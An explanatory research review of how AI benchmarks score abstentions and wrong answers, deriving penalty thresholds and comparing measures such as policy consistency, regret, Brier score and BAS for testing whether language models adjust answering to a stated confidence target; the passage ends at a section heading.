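Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include graduate-level science questions (GPQA), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), software repairs checked by tests (SWE-bench) and the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rating instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations.

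In four of the ten benchmarks, a language model does at least some of the grading. This adds a small incentive to guess, because the grader will occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right. The gain from guessing is larger and more predictable on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro, another of the nine, offers ten options per question, so random guessing scores about 10% and abstaining scores 0%.

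The survey is small and dates from September 2025, but a more recent collection of benchmarks is similar. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index that the testing firm uses to rank models, which is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Most of the nine grade tasks as passed or failed, or compare finished work. Only AA-Omniscience has a listed scoring method that gives credit for declining to answer, and the component that does so carries 5% of the index's weight.

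OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, illustrates the problem using results from two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is 2 points higher than the other model's, yet it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, or 49 more per hundred questions. Accuracy doesn't reflect these extra errors. The comparison isn't a clean test of guessing, because the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer.

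### From a penalty to a threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. With an error penalty of L, and still 0 points for abstaining, answering earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

It pays if this is above zero, which means p > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t, and solving for the penalty gives L = t / (1 − t). Wang and colleagues' largest penalty, 100, gives a threshold of 100/101, or 0.990, which is the roughly 99% quoted earlier. Their smallest penalty, 0.1, gives a threshold of 0.09.

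The table shows four thresholds with their penalties. The last two columns give the expected points on the ten questions for a model that always answers and for one that answers only when p exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Error penalty L | Always answering | Answering only when p exceeds t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −5.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −28.0 | 2.0 |

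Kalai and colleagues discuss these thresholds, but their preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. Anyone who copies the penalty of 2 will set the break-even point at two-thirds instead of 75%. A model with a 70% chance of being correct would then gain 0.1 points on average by answering, but only by breaking the instruction to answer only above 75%.

A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order of the two models on SimpleQA. If each wrong answer lost L points and the models' answers stayed the same, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26L points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score 24 − 75L. The scores are equal at L = 2/49, or about 0.04, and GPT-5-thinking-mini leads at any larger penalty. At L = 1 the scores are −4 and −51, both below the 0 a model would get by abstaining on every question.

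An examiner can also set the penalty for a wrong answer so that a blind guess scores zero on average. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so the penalty must be 1/(k − 1). For MMLU-Pro's ten options, that is one-ninth of a point. Answering still raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 10%, so a model that can rule out a single option should still guess. The penalty must be much larger to make answering worthwhile only at high confidence.

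When penalties are large, luck can decide the result of a short test. At t = 0.99 the penalty is 99 points, so one error cancels 99 right answers. The effect is already strong at t = 0.9. A model's best strategy on the ten questions is to answer only the four on which p is 0.95. It gets all four right 81% of the time and scores 4. Otherwise it scores −6 or less, even though it made the best choice on every question.

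Examiners can avoid negative marks altogether by giving partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues mention in passing that this is equivalent to a penalty, and rescaling the points shows why:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 0 | −L |
| Add L to each | 1 + L | L | 0 |
| Divide by 1 + L | 1 | L / (1 + L) | 0 |

The credit for abstaining is now t. A penalty of 3 points for each error is therefore equivalent to no penalty and 0.75 points for each abstention. Every model's total changes by the same formula, so the ranking and the best strategy stay the same. At t = 0.75, the score on the ten questions rises from −5.2 to 6.2 for the model that always answers, and from 3.2 to 8.3 for the model that follows the threshold.

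The two versions are equivalent in points, but models could still behave differently under them. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models were often more cautious when a choice was framed as a bet. Similarly, a prompt that sets a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer might produce more abstentions than one that offers 0.75 points for "I don't know".

### Showing the model the penalty

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give as examples several Indian entrance exams, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America and earlier versions of American tests such as the SAT. The instructions for these exams state the marking scheme, and candidates often know how sure they should be before guessing. Researchers who penalised language models for errors mostly left the penalty out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues name one notable exception, Wu and colleagues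 (2025), whose prompts stated the penalties.

The proposal is to add a statement to each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The preprint's term for this is an "explicit confidence target", and a question with such a statement is an "open rubric". At t = 0, the statement could be a request for a best guess, as in an ordinary exam.

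One reason to show the model the penalty is that nobody could agree on a hidden one. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer causes, but that harm depends on the question, the application and its users. Developers whose models did badly under a hidden penalty could object to the chosen value, much as students could object to an exam that penalises errors by an unspecified amount. If the prompt states the confidence threshold, the grading is objective even if the threshold's value is arbitrary or random.

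Hiding the penalty L also means that no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always correct. On the ten questions, the best strategy is to answer all ten at L = 0, seven at L = 1 and four at L = 9. A model that isn't given L has to use the same strategy throughout, so it loses points whenever another would be better. If L is provided, the model can use the best strategy each time.

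Kalai and colleagues call the ideal response to an open rubric "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, and otherwise says "I don't know". The preprint reverses this condition at one point, prescribing "I don't know" when the chance of being correct is above the target. The name is slightly misleading, because the property requires confidence-sensitivity as well as good confidence estimates. An experimenter can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

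The preprint also departs from earlier work by putting these statements into established benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of building more hallucination tests. The reasoning is that a few special tests have little influence on developers while the main scoreboards reward guessing. That is probably right, but the change would mean more work for the people who run the benchmarks. Scores at t = 0.9 can't be compared with years of published accuracy figures, so they would also have to run the test at t = 0 to continue the old series.

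Open rubrics make the penalty fair to the models, but someone still has to choose it. A score at t = 0.75 is useful to a clinic only if a wrong answer there does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Models can also give useful responses that don't fit the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A model might say that a birthday is in autumn without knowing the date, hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. The simplest version of the scheme also counts a biography with ten false statements as one error, the same as a biography with one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the three categories are incomplete but defend them as an improvement on right-or-wrong grading, which has no separate category for "I don't know".

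### What one fixed penalty can show

Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but at a single rate. AA-Omniscience consists of short, difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which models answer without search tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, score 0, the same as abstentions.

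The penalty changes the ranking of models considerably. In the first results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of the questions right, but it answered 81% of the rest wrongly. That is about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right but answered just 26% of the rest wrongly, so it scored higher, at about −6.

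Only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the score, though a rare case in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Zero is also a useful baseline, because a model that answered only when its chance of being correct was above 50% would score higher than that on average. The models below zero must therefore have answered many questions they should have skipped. We can't tell from the score whether they overestimated their chances or estimated them fairly and answered anyway.

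The models may also not have known how cautious to be. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, this instruction gives neither a threshold nor a penalty, so it is not an open rubric. A model that abstains below 90% confidence follows it as well as one that abstains below 50%. On the ten questions, the first would score 3.6 points and the second 4.2, so a model can lose points through caution that the instruction seems to encourage.

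Models have since improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* presents a version launched in October 2026, for which the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, but the top three are Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Which model ranks first depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. The published figures for Carbon imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. With these answers, Carbon leads at any penalty above about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%, and Fable 5.1 leads below that. But the models gave these answers under one instruction. If the prompt had announced a penalty of 9, Fable 5.1 might have abstained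 on most of the questions it got wrong, or it might still have answered them all.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is even easier to misread. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully right, so a model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it got at most about 48% of the questions right, since its main score is not among the top three. The rate also rises when a model replaces abstentions with right answers, because the denominator shrinks. If Fable 5.1 replaced one abstention per hundred questions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise by 1 point and its hallucination rate by about 2 points. These changes would almost exactly cancel in the firm's overall index, which gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

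RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, lets models choose how many points to risk on each diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. The models gave each diagnosis a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know", which scored 0. At high confidence, a right diagnosis earned full points and a wrong one lost the same number. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but not the highest confidence-weighted score. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

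Equal gains and losses put the threshold at 50% here too, and may make the confidence scale less informative than it looks. If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, a diagnosis with stake w and probability p of being right earns w(2p − 1) points on average. This grows with w whenever p is above 0.5, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence in every diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong and abstain on the others. A model that honestly reported modest confidence at p = 0.6 would earn less than one that exaggerated, so the score would not be a proper scoring rule.

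Benchmarks like these discourage guessing, and their scores are informative for a user to whom a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. But testing with a single penalty, like testing at a single threshold, can't show whether a model adjusts when the stated value changes. At L = 1, a model that adjusts to the penalty and one that always answers the seven questions it is most likely to get right both have an expected score of 4.2 points on the ten questions. If L rises to 9, the first model skips the three questions on which p is 0.6 and has an expected score of 2, while the second still answers them and has an expected score of −7.

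A developer who trained a model to do well at L = 1 would have no reason to prefer the first model to the second. Reported improvements are ambiguous for the same reason. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of its Muse Spark 1.1 because the model now declines to answer more often instead of answering wrongly. The model may have become better at adjusting to risk, or it may answer less often whatever the risk, and only scores at several thresholds could distinguish the two.

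## Which measures reveal that a model ignores the threshold?

To detect a fixed strategy, an experimenter has to ask the same questions at several thresholds. Only the threshold or penalty in the prompt changes between runs, and the experimenter scores each run by the rule in its prompt.

### Scoring the same questions at several thresholds

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) test models at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with matching penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the expected points per question when these are applied to the ten questions from earlier, of which four have a 0.95 chance of a right answer, three have a 0.6 chance and three have a 0.2 chance.

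| Behaviour | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.52 | −2.80 | −0.615 |
| Always answer only the seven surest | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.70 | 0.105 |
| Always answer only the four surest | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.315 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the threshold | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.390 |

No fixed strategy matches the last row at all four thresholds, but the gap can be small. A model that always answers the four questions it is surest of scores about four-fifths of the best possible average while ignoring the threshold in the prompt.

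The average also depends on the scale. In their prompts, Kalai and colleagues mostly used an equivalent scale that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, because its incentives are easier to understand. On that scale, following the threshold averages 0.77, answering only the seven surest questions 0.72, answering only the four surest 0.70, always answering 0.62 and always abstaining 0.54. The best fixed strategy is therefore to answer seven questions, compared with four on the penalty scale. High thresholds count for less in this average, because a loss of one point at t = 0.9 on the penalty scale becomes a loss of a tenth of a point. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

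A poor score doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. Kalai and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and told them how answers would be scored. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. All four did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough given how often they were wrong.

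### What an average over all thresholds measures

Four thresholds are only a sample of those a user might choose. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a rescaled Brier score.

Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence c exceeds t, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the scale of 1, t and 0, it scores y at every threshold below c, which is a share c of the range. At every threshold above c it abstains and scores t, which contributes the integral of t from c to 1, or (1 − c²)/2. The average is therefore

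cy + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + y)/2 − (c − y)²/2

The two sides are equal because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. Over a whole test, the average is (1 + accuracy)/2 minus half the Brier score, so among models with the same accuracy, the one with the lowest Brier score has the highest average. On the ten questions, a model that states the true chances and follows them gets 0.81 − 0.139/2 = 0.7405.

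Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result on a scale from −1 to 1, where it becomes y − (c − y)². They also show that any weighting of the thresholds produces a strictly proper score if it gives some weight to every part of the range, and that one weighting that favours thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a rescaled log score.

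The same formula applies to fixed strategies. A model that answers a question at every threshold acts as if it were 100% confident, and one that always abstains on it acts as if it were 0% confident. A fixed strategy therefore gets the same score as a forecaster who states only 0% or 100%. On the ten questions, always answering scores 0.62, answering only the seven surest scores 0.71, answering only the four surest scores 0.68, and always abstaining scores 0.50.

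The formula also gives the most that a model can gain by reacting. On a question with chance p of a right answer, following the threshold earns (1 + p²)/2 on average. The best fixed choice is to always answer, which earns p, or to always abstain, which earns ½. The gain from reacting is

(1 − p)²/2 if p is at least 0.5, and p²/2 if it is less

The gain is largest at p = 0.5 (0.125) and almost disappears at p = 0.95 (0.00125). A test on which the model knows nearly everything or nearly nothing therefore gives very little weight to confidence-sensitivity. On the ten questions, the total gain is 0.0305, and the three questions with p = 0.6 account for 0.024 of it. An experimenter testing for sensitivity needs many questions that the model has a roughly even chance of answering correctly.

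Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the penalty version of the score instead. The result is their Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS. A right answer contributes c, and a wrong one contributes c + ln(1 − c). If the chance of being right is p, the expected contribution is

c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The slope of the expected score, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at c = p, so BAS is also a proper score. On the ten questions, the model that states the true chances scores 0.397, the one that always states 62% scores 0.252, and the one that always states 97% scores −0.362.

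BAS differs from the Brier version only in how much weight it gives high thresholds. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) turns BAS into the score of Wu, Liu and colleagues. Without that weighting, the loss for a wrong answer rises from 1.40 points at 90% confidence to 4.30 at 99.5%, and is infinite at 100%. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap the confidence at 99.99%, so the largest loss is 8.21 points. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate confidence estimates for AI agents, warns that one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the score.

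This severity lets BAS separate models that score alike on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error, 68.1% and 68.8%, but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers. Recalibrating Llama's confidence on a separate set of questions raised its BAS to 0.02. This prevented reckless answers, but the recalibrated confidence was hardly more useful than a constant. Always abstaining scores 0, and a model with Llama's 19.4% accuracy that stated 19.4% confidence every time would also score about 0.02.

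None of these averages measures how the model responds to a threshold, because the evaluator applies the thresholds to c. A model that states its true chance of being correct gets the best possible Brier score and BAS for its knowledge, even if it answers every question regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

Wang and colleagues' RiskEval framework states the penalty L for a wrong answer in the prompt. It then measures policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model answers when its confidence c is at least the threshold t = L/(1 + L) and abstains when c is below t.

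Policy consistency counts a near miss the same as a gross error, so Wang and colleagues also measure regret, the expected points that a decision gives up. If the stated confidence is correct, answering earns

c − (1 − c)L = (1 + L)(c − t)

When c is below t, this is negative, and a model that answers anyway loses (1 + L)(t − c) compared with abstaining. When c is above t, a model that abstains gives up (1 + L)(c − t). Dividing by 1 + L stops large penalties from dominating:

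Normalised regret = |c − t| if the decision contradicts c, and 0 if it does not

For example, when t = 0.9, normalised regret is 0.3 for answering at 60% confidence and 0.01 for answering at 89%, but both answers lower policy consistency equally.

The table gives both measures on the ten questions for models that state the true chances. One model responds to the threshold but is too cautious, so it answers seven questions at t = 0, four at 0.5 and 0.75, and none at 0.9.

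| Behaviour | Policy consistency at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | Average | Average normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.150 |
| Always answer only the seven surest | 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.775 | 0.049 |
| Always answer only the four surest | 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.775 | 0.068 |
| Always abstain | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.233 |
| React too cautiously | 0.7, 0.7, 1, 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.028 |
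| Follow the threshold | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

When stated confidence is correct, regret is the shortfall from the best possible score on the scale of 1, t and 0. Always answering, for instance, has a regret of 0.15 against a best possible average of 0.77, so it averages 0.62.

The first of two problems, also visible in the table, is that policy consistency can be higher for a model that ignores the threshold than for one that reacts to it. A model that always answers the four questions it is most confident about averages 0.775, while the overcautious model, which reacts in the right direction, averages only 0.750. Regret puts these two in a better order, but it doesn't identify fixed strategies either. A regret of 0.05 could come from a model that ignores the threshold or from one that reacts with too much or too little caution.

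Reporting policy consistency at each penalty is much more informative than reporting one average, because the average depends heavily on which penalties the experimenter includes. At low penalties, almost any stated confidence justifies an answer, so a model that always answers looks consistent. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, averaged 0.772 on Humanity's Last Exam over all the penalties that Wang and colleagues tried, but 0.403 over penalties of 10 or more.

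Policy consistency and regret also fail to detect overconfidence. Suppose a model always answers, claims 99.5% confidence each time and gets 62% of its answers right. At a penalty of 100, the break-even confidence is about 99.01%, so each decision fits the model's claim. The model has perfect policy consistency and zero regret at every penalty up to 100, even though at a penalty of 100 it loses an average of more than 37 points per question.

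Something similar happened with a real model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At penalties of 10 or more, Gemma 3n stated an average confidence of 0.998. Its policy consistency was 0.982 and its normalised regret 0.002, yet it lost points overall. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 0.811, which was well below its accuracy and low enough that it should have abstained almost every time. Because it answered anyway, its policy consistency was only 0.021, but its score was slightly positive. Ranking the two models by policy consistency would therefore put Gemma 3n first, even though it scored lower.

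Neither measure detects overconfidence, because neither uses the answer key. Adding a calibration measure fixes this. For example, the model that claims 99.5% confidence has an expected calibration error of 0.375. But a calibration measure won't detect a model that always answers the four questions it is surest of, whatever the threshold, because that model's confidence is already correct.

The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence from token probabilities twice, first without an option to abstain and then under instructions that stated a threshold. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the confidence from the first measurement. When they used the second measurement instead, the threshold seemed to have little effect of its own, because that confidence already reflected the decision to abstain. In RiskEval, the model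 states its confidence in the same reply as its answer. That confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so the timing may matter less there, but it is safer to measure confidence in a separate run without a threshold.

### Comparing with the best fixed strategy

The several-threshold table suggests a direct remedy: check whether the model scored more than any fixed strategy would have. Nobody knows p for each question in a real test, but an experimenter can build fixed strategies from the model's own record by taking its decisions at one threshold and scoring them at all the others. Always abstaining is another fixed strategy, and its score can be calculated without data.

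If the model that follows the threshold reused its t = 0 decisions at all four thresholds, it would average −0.615 points on the ten questions. Reusing its t = 0.5 decisions would average 0.105, and reusing those from either 0.75 or 0.9 would average 0.315. Its actual average is 0.390, which is 0.075 above the best of these fixed strategies. A model that uses a fixed strategy can't score above the best one, because its own behaviour is one of the strategies in the comparison.

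Picking the best of several fixed strategies after seeing their scores favours whichever was lucky. With a small test, it is better to choose the strategy using half the questions and compare it with the model on the other half.

Kalai and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. GPT-5 got 50% of the questions right when the prompt told it always to guess. Assuming it answered every question, those answers would have scored zero at a penalty of 1. When the prompt included the scoring rule for that penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.18. Its average over the two conditions was 0.34 points per question, compared with 0.25 for answering everything. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right when told to guess, and by the same calculation it scored only 0.02 more than it would have by answering everything. GPT-5's larger gain doesn't necessarily mean it was more sensitive to the penalty, since a model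 that knows more of the answers has less to gain by abstaining.

A positive lead is good evidence that a model benefits from reacting to the threshold, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the model ignores it. The overcautious model from the earlier table reacts but averages 0.31 points, just below the 0.315 of the four-surest strategy. Similarly, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment had become more cautious, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than always abstaining.

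### Abstention and accuracy at each threshold

The simplest way to test whether a model reacts to the threshold is to plot its abstention rate at each threshold. Every fixed strategy gives a flat line. On the ten questions, a model that follows the threshold abstains on none at t = 0, on 30% at 0.5, and on 60% at 0.75 and 0.9. The plot doesn't require an answer key or the model's stated confidence, so overconfident claims can't distort it.

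Even a perfect model's line can have a flat stretch. Here it is level from 0.75 to 0.9 because none of the ten questions has a chance of being answered correctly that falls between those values. An experimenter needs enough thresholds, and questions of enough different difficulties, for a good model's decisions to change with the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues use 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

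The prompt can also cause a flat line. With the wording that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then wrote 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of these the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Their main experiment used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate at that threshold. That choice is reasonable for studying how the model abstains, but it would exaggerate how well the model follows an ordinary instruction.

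The abstention rate doesn't show which questions a model skips. Suppose a model abstains on 0%, 30%, 60% and 60% of the questions as the threshold rises, but picks them at random. Its abstention curve is perfect, but it averages −0.135 points because its accuracy on the questions it answers stays at 62% instead of rising with the threshold. Plotting that accuracy beside the abstention rate reveals the problem.

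Wu, Liu and colleagues combine the two curves into one number. They divide the share of questions answered rightly by the share answered wrongly, averaging each share over the thresholds first, and compare the result with the same ratio at t = 0:

Gain = ln(ratio over all thresholds / ratio at t = 0)

Wu, Liu and colleagues call this the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. On the ten questions, the model that follows the threshold is right on 48.5% of questions and wrong on 14%, averaged over the four thresholds, a ratio of 3.46. At t = 0 its ratio is 62/38, or 1.63, so the gain is about 0.75. Any fixed strategy that answers some questions has a gain of zero, and so does the model that abstains at random, because its right and wrong answers fall by the same proportion. In most of their experiments, the researchers themselves apply the thresholds to the model's stated confidence. A test of confidence-sensitivity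 has to calculate the gain from decisions that the model made with the threshold in its prompt.

They also propose two checks at each threshold. The accuracy of the answers a model gives should be above t, and the accuracy it would have had on the questions it skipped should be below t. The second check needs a run in which the model has to answer every question, to show how it would have answered the ones it skipped. Always answering gives 62% accuracy, so it fails the first check at t = 0.75 and 0.9.

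The fixed strategy of answering the four surest questions does much better. Its answers are 95% accurate, and it would have got 40% of the skipped questions right, so it passes both checks at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At t = 0.5 it should have answered the three questions with p = 0.6, but the three with p = 0.2 lower the average for the skipped questions and hide the mistake. It fails only at t = 0, where a model should never abstain, so a test with only high thresholds would miss this kind of model.

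### Counting reversals

The curves combine decisions over many questions, but a model's decisions on a single question should also be consistent across thresholds. If it answers at a threshold of 0.9, it should also answer at 0.5. A reversal is a question that the model answers at a higher threshold but abstains from at a lower one. A model that compared a stable confidence with the threshold would have no reversals, however badly calibrated it was.

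Counting reversals therefore exposes models whose abstention curve looks right for the wrong reason. The model that abstains at random, with rates of 0%, 30%, 60% and 60%, would have at least one reversal on 36% of questions. But the count can't detect fixed strategies, because they never change a decision.

Some reversals are noise from the random choice of words. An experimenter can estimate this noise by repeating each threshold and counting how often the decision changes, or can have the model always choose its most probable next token, as Kumaran and colleagues did with most of their models. Reversals should be most common when confidence is close to the threshold. If they are just as common when confidence is far from it, the model is probably not comparing the two.

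### Fitting a curve to the decisions

Kumaran and colleagues describe the whole pattern with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It predicts the log-odds of abstaining, which are the logarithm of the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering:

log-odds of abstaining = b₀ + b₁T + b₂C + b₃D

T is the threshold in the prompt and C is the model's confidence without a threshold, both from 0 to 100. D is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, which helps separate the model's confidence from the difficulty of the question. If the model reacts correctly, b₁ is positive (a higher threshold means more abstention) and b₂ is negative.

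The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the log-odds are zero. Solving for T gives its indifference threshold:

T* = −b₀/b₁ − (b₂/b₁)C − (b₃/b₁)D

Three quantities describe the policy:

| Parameter | Formula | Value for a model that follows the threshold exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | −b₂/b₁ | 1 |
| Shift | −b₀/b₁ | 0 |
| Policy temperature | 1/b₁ | close to 0 |

The scale is how many points the indifference threshold rises for each one-point rise in confidence. The shift moves the indifference threshold up or down at every confidence level, so a negative shift makes the model more cautious. Policy temperature measures how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining, and is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

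Suppose b₀ = 2, b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = −0.1, and difficulty has no effect. The scale is 1, the shift is −20 and the policy temperature is 10 points. At 80% confidence, the indifference threshold is 60, and the model abstains 27% of the time at a threshold of 50, 73% at 70 and 88% at 80. The model reacts to the threshold but is about 20 points too cautious. Neither policy consistency nor the total score could reveal this.

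Scale and shift are easy to misread when considered separately. With a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −40, the indifference threshold is exactly right at 80% confidence but 10 points too low at 60%. The shift alone would suggest a much more cautious model, because it is the indifference threshold at zero confidence.

The fitted scale and shift also depend on how the experimenter measures confidence. A model could follow its threshold perfectly while its measured confidence ranges only from 50% to 100%, so that a true 0% appears as 50% and a true 60% as 80%. The fit would then give a scale of 2 and a shift of −100, even though the model applies the threshold correctly. This is a real risk because stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the range. Kumaran and colleagues reduce it by calibrating token probabilities on a separate set of 1,000 questions before fitting the curve.

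If a model ignores the threshold, b₁ is zero, its policy temperature is infinite and its scale is undefined. An estimate of b₁ just above zero can produce a very large scale, so a large scale is not evidence of good judgement. b₁ and its margin of error are therefore the first things to check. The margin must account for the same questions appearing at every threshold, and Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be slightly too small. At the other extreme, a perfectly sharp policy makes the best-fitting b₁ infinite, so the regression has no finite solution.

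### Which measure detects which failure

The table assumes that every model except the one claiming 99.5% states its true chances, and that the experimenter tests the four thresholds used above.

| Measure | Always answers | Always answers only the four surest | Claims 99.5% and always answers | Abstains more as t rises, but at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, AUROC, Brier score and BAS | No | No | Yes | No |
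| Policy consistency and regret | At high thresholds | At low thresholds | No | Above t = 0 |
| Lead over the best fixed strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstention rate against threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain in the ratio of right to wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversals | No | No | No | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes, b₁ is zero | Yes, b₁ is zero | Yes, b₁ is zero | Yes, b₂ is zero |

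## Do models answer less often when errors cost more?

A model that answers only when p > L/(1 + L) should abstain more as the error penalty L rises. Three experiments tested this by stating the penalty in the prompt. On most question sets, the models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, March 2025) is the earliest of these studies. It compared models under low and high penalties, and Kalai and colleagues named it as an exception to the usual practice of hiding the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, November 2025) raised the penalty to 100. RiskEval (Wang and colleagues, January 2026) also recorded the models' stated confidence.

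| | Wu and colleagues | Mohamadi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 | 10, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Questions | 1,273 medical (MedQA), 1,531 general (MMLU), 448 graduate science (GPQA) | 1,319 school mathematics (GSM8K), 1,273 MedQA, 448 GPQA | 128 each from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, and the Diamond subset of GPQA |
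| How to abstain | Write the letter N | Choose or write "I don't know" | Write ABSTAIN |
| Penalty L | 0.125, 0.25, 4 and 8 | 1, 5, 25 and 100 | 0.1 to 100 |
| Break-even confidence | 11%, 20%, 80% and 89% | 50%, 83%, 96% and 99% | 9% to 99% |

Wu and colleagues' low penalties are rescaled here because their prompts gave 4 or 8 points for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong one. All three prompts list the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Wu and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues also tell the model to score as high as it can. RiskEval omits this instruction and asks for the model's "best answer", which may itself encourage answering. No prompt gives the break-even confidence, so the model has to work it out from the penalty.

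### How often the models abstained

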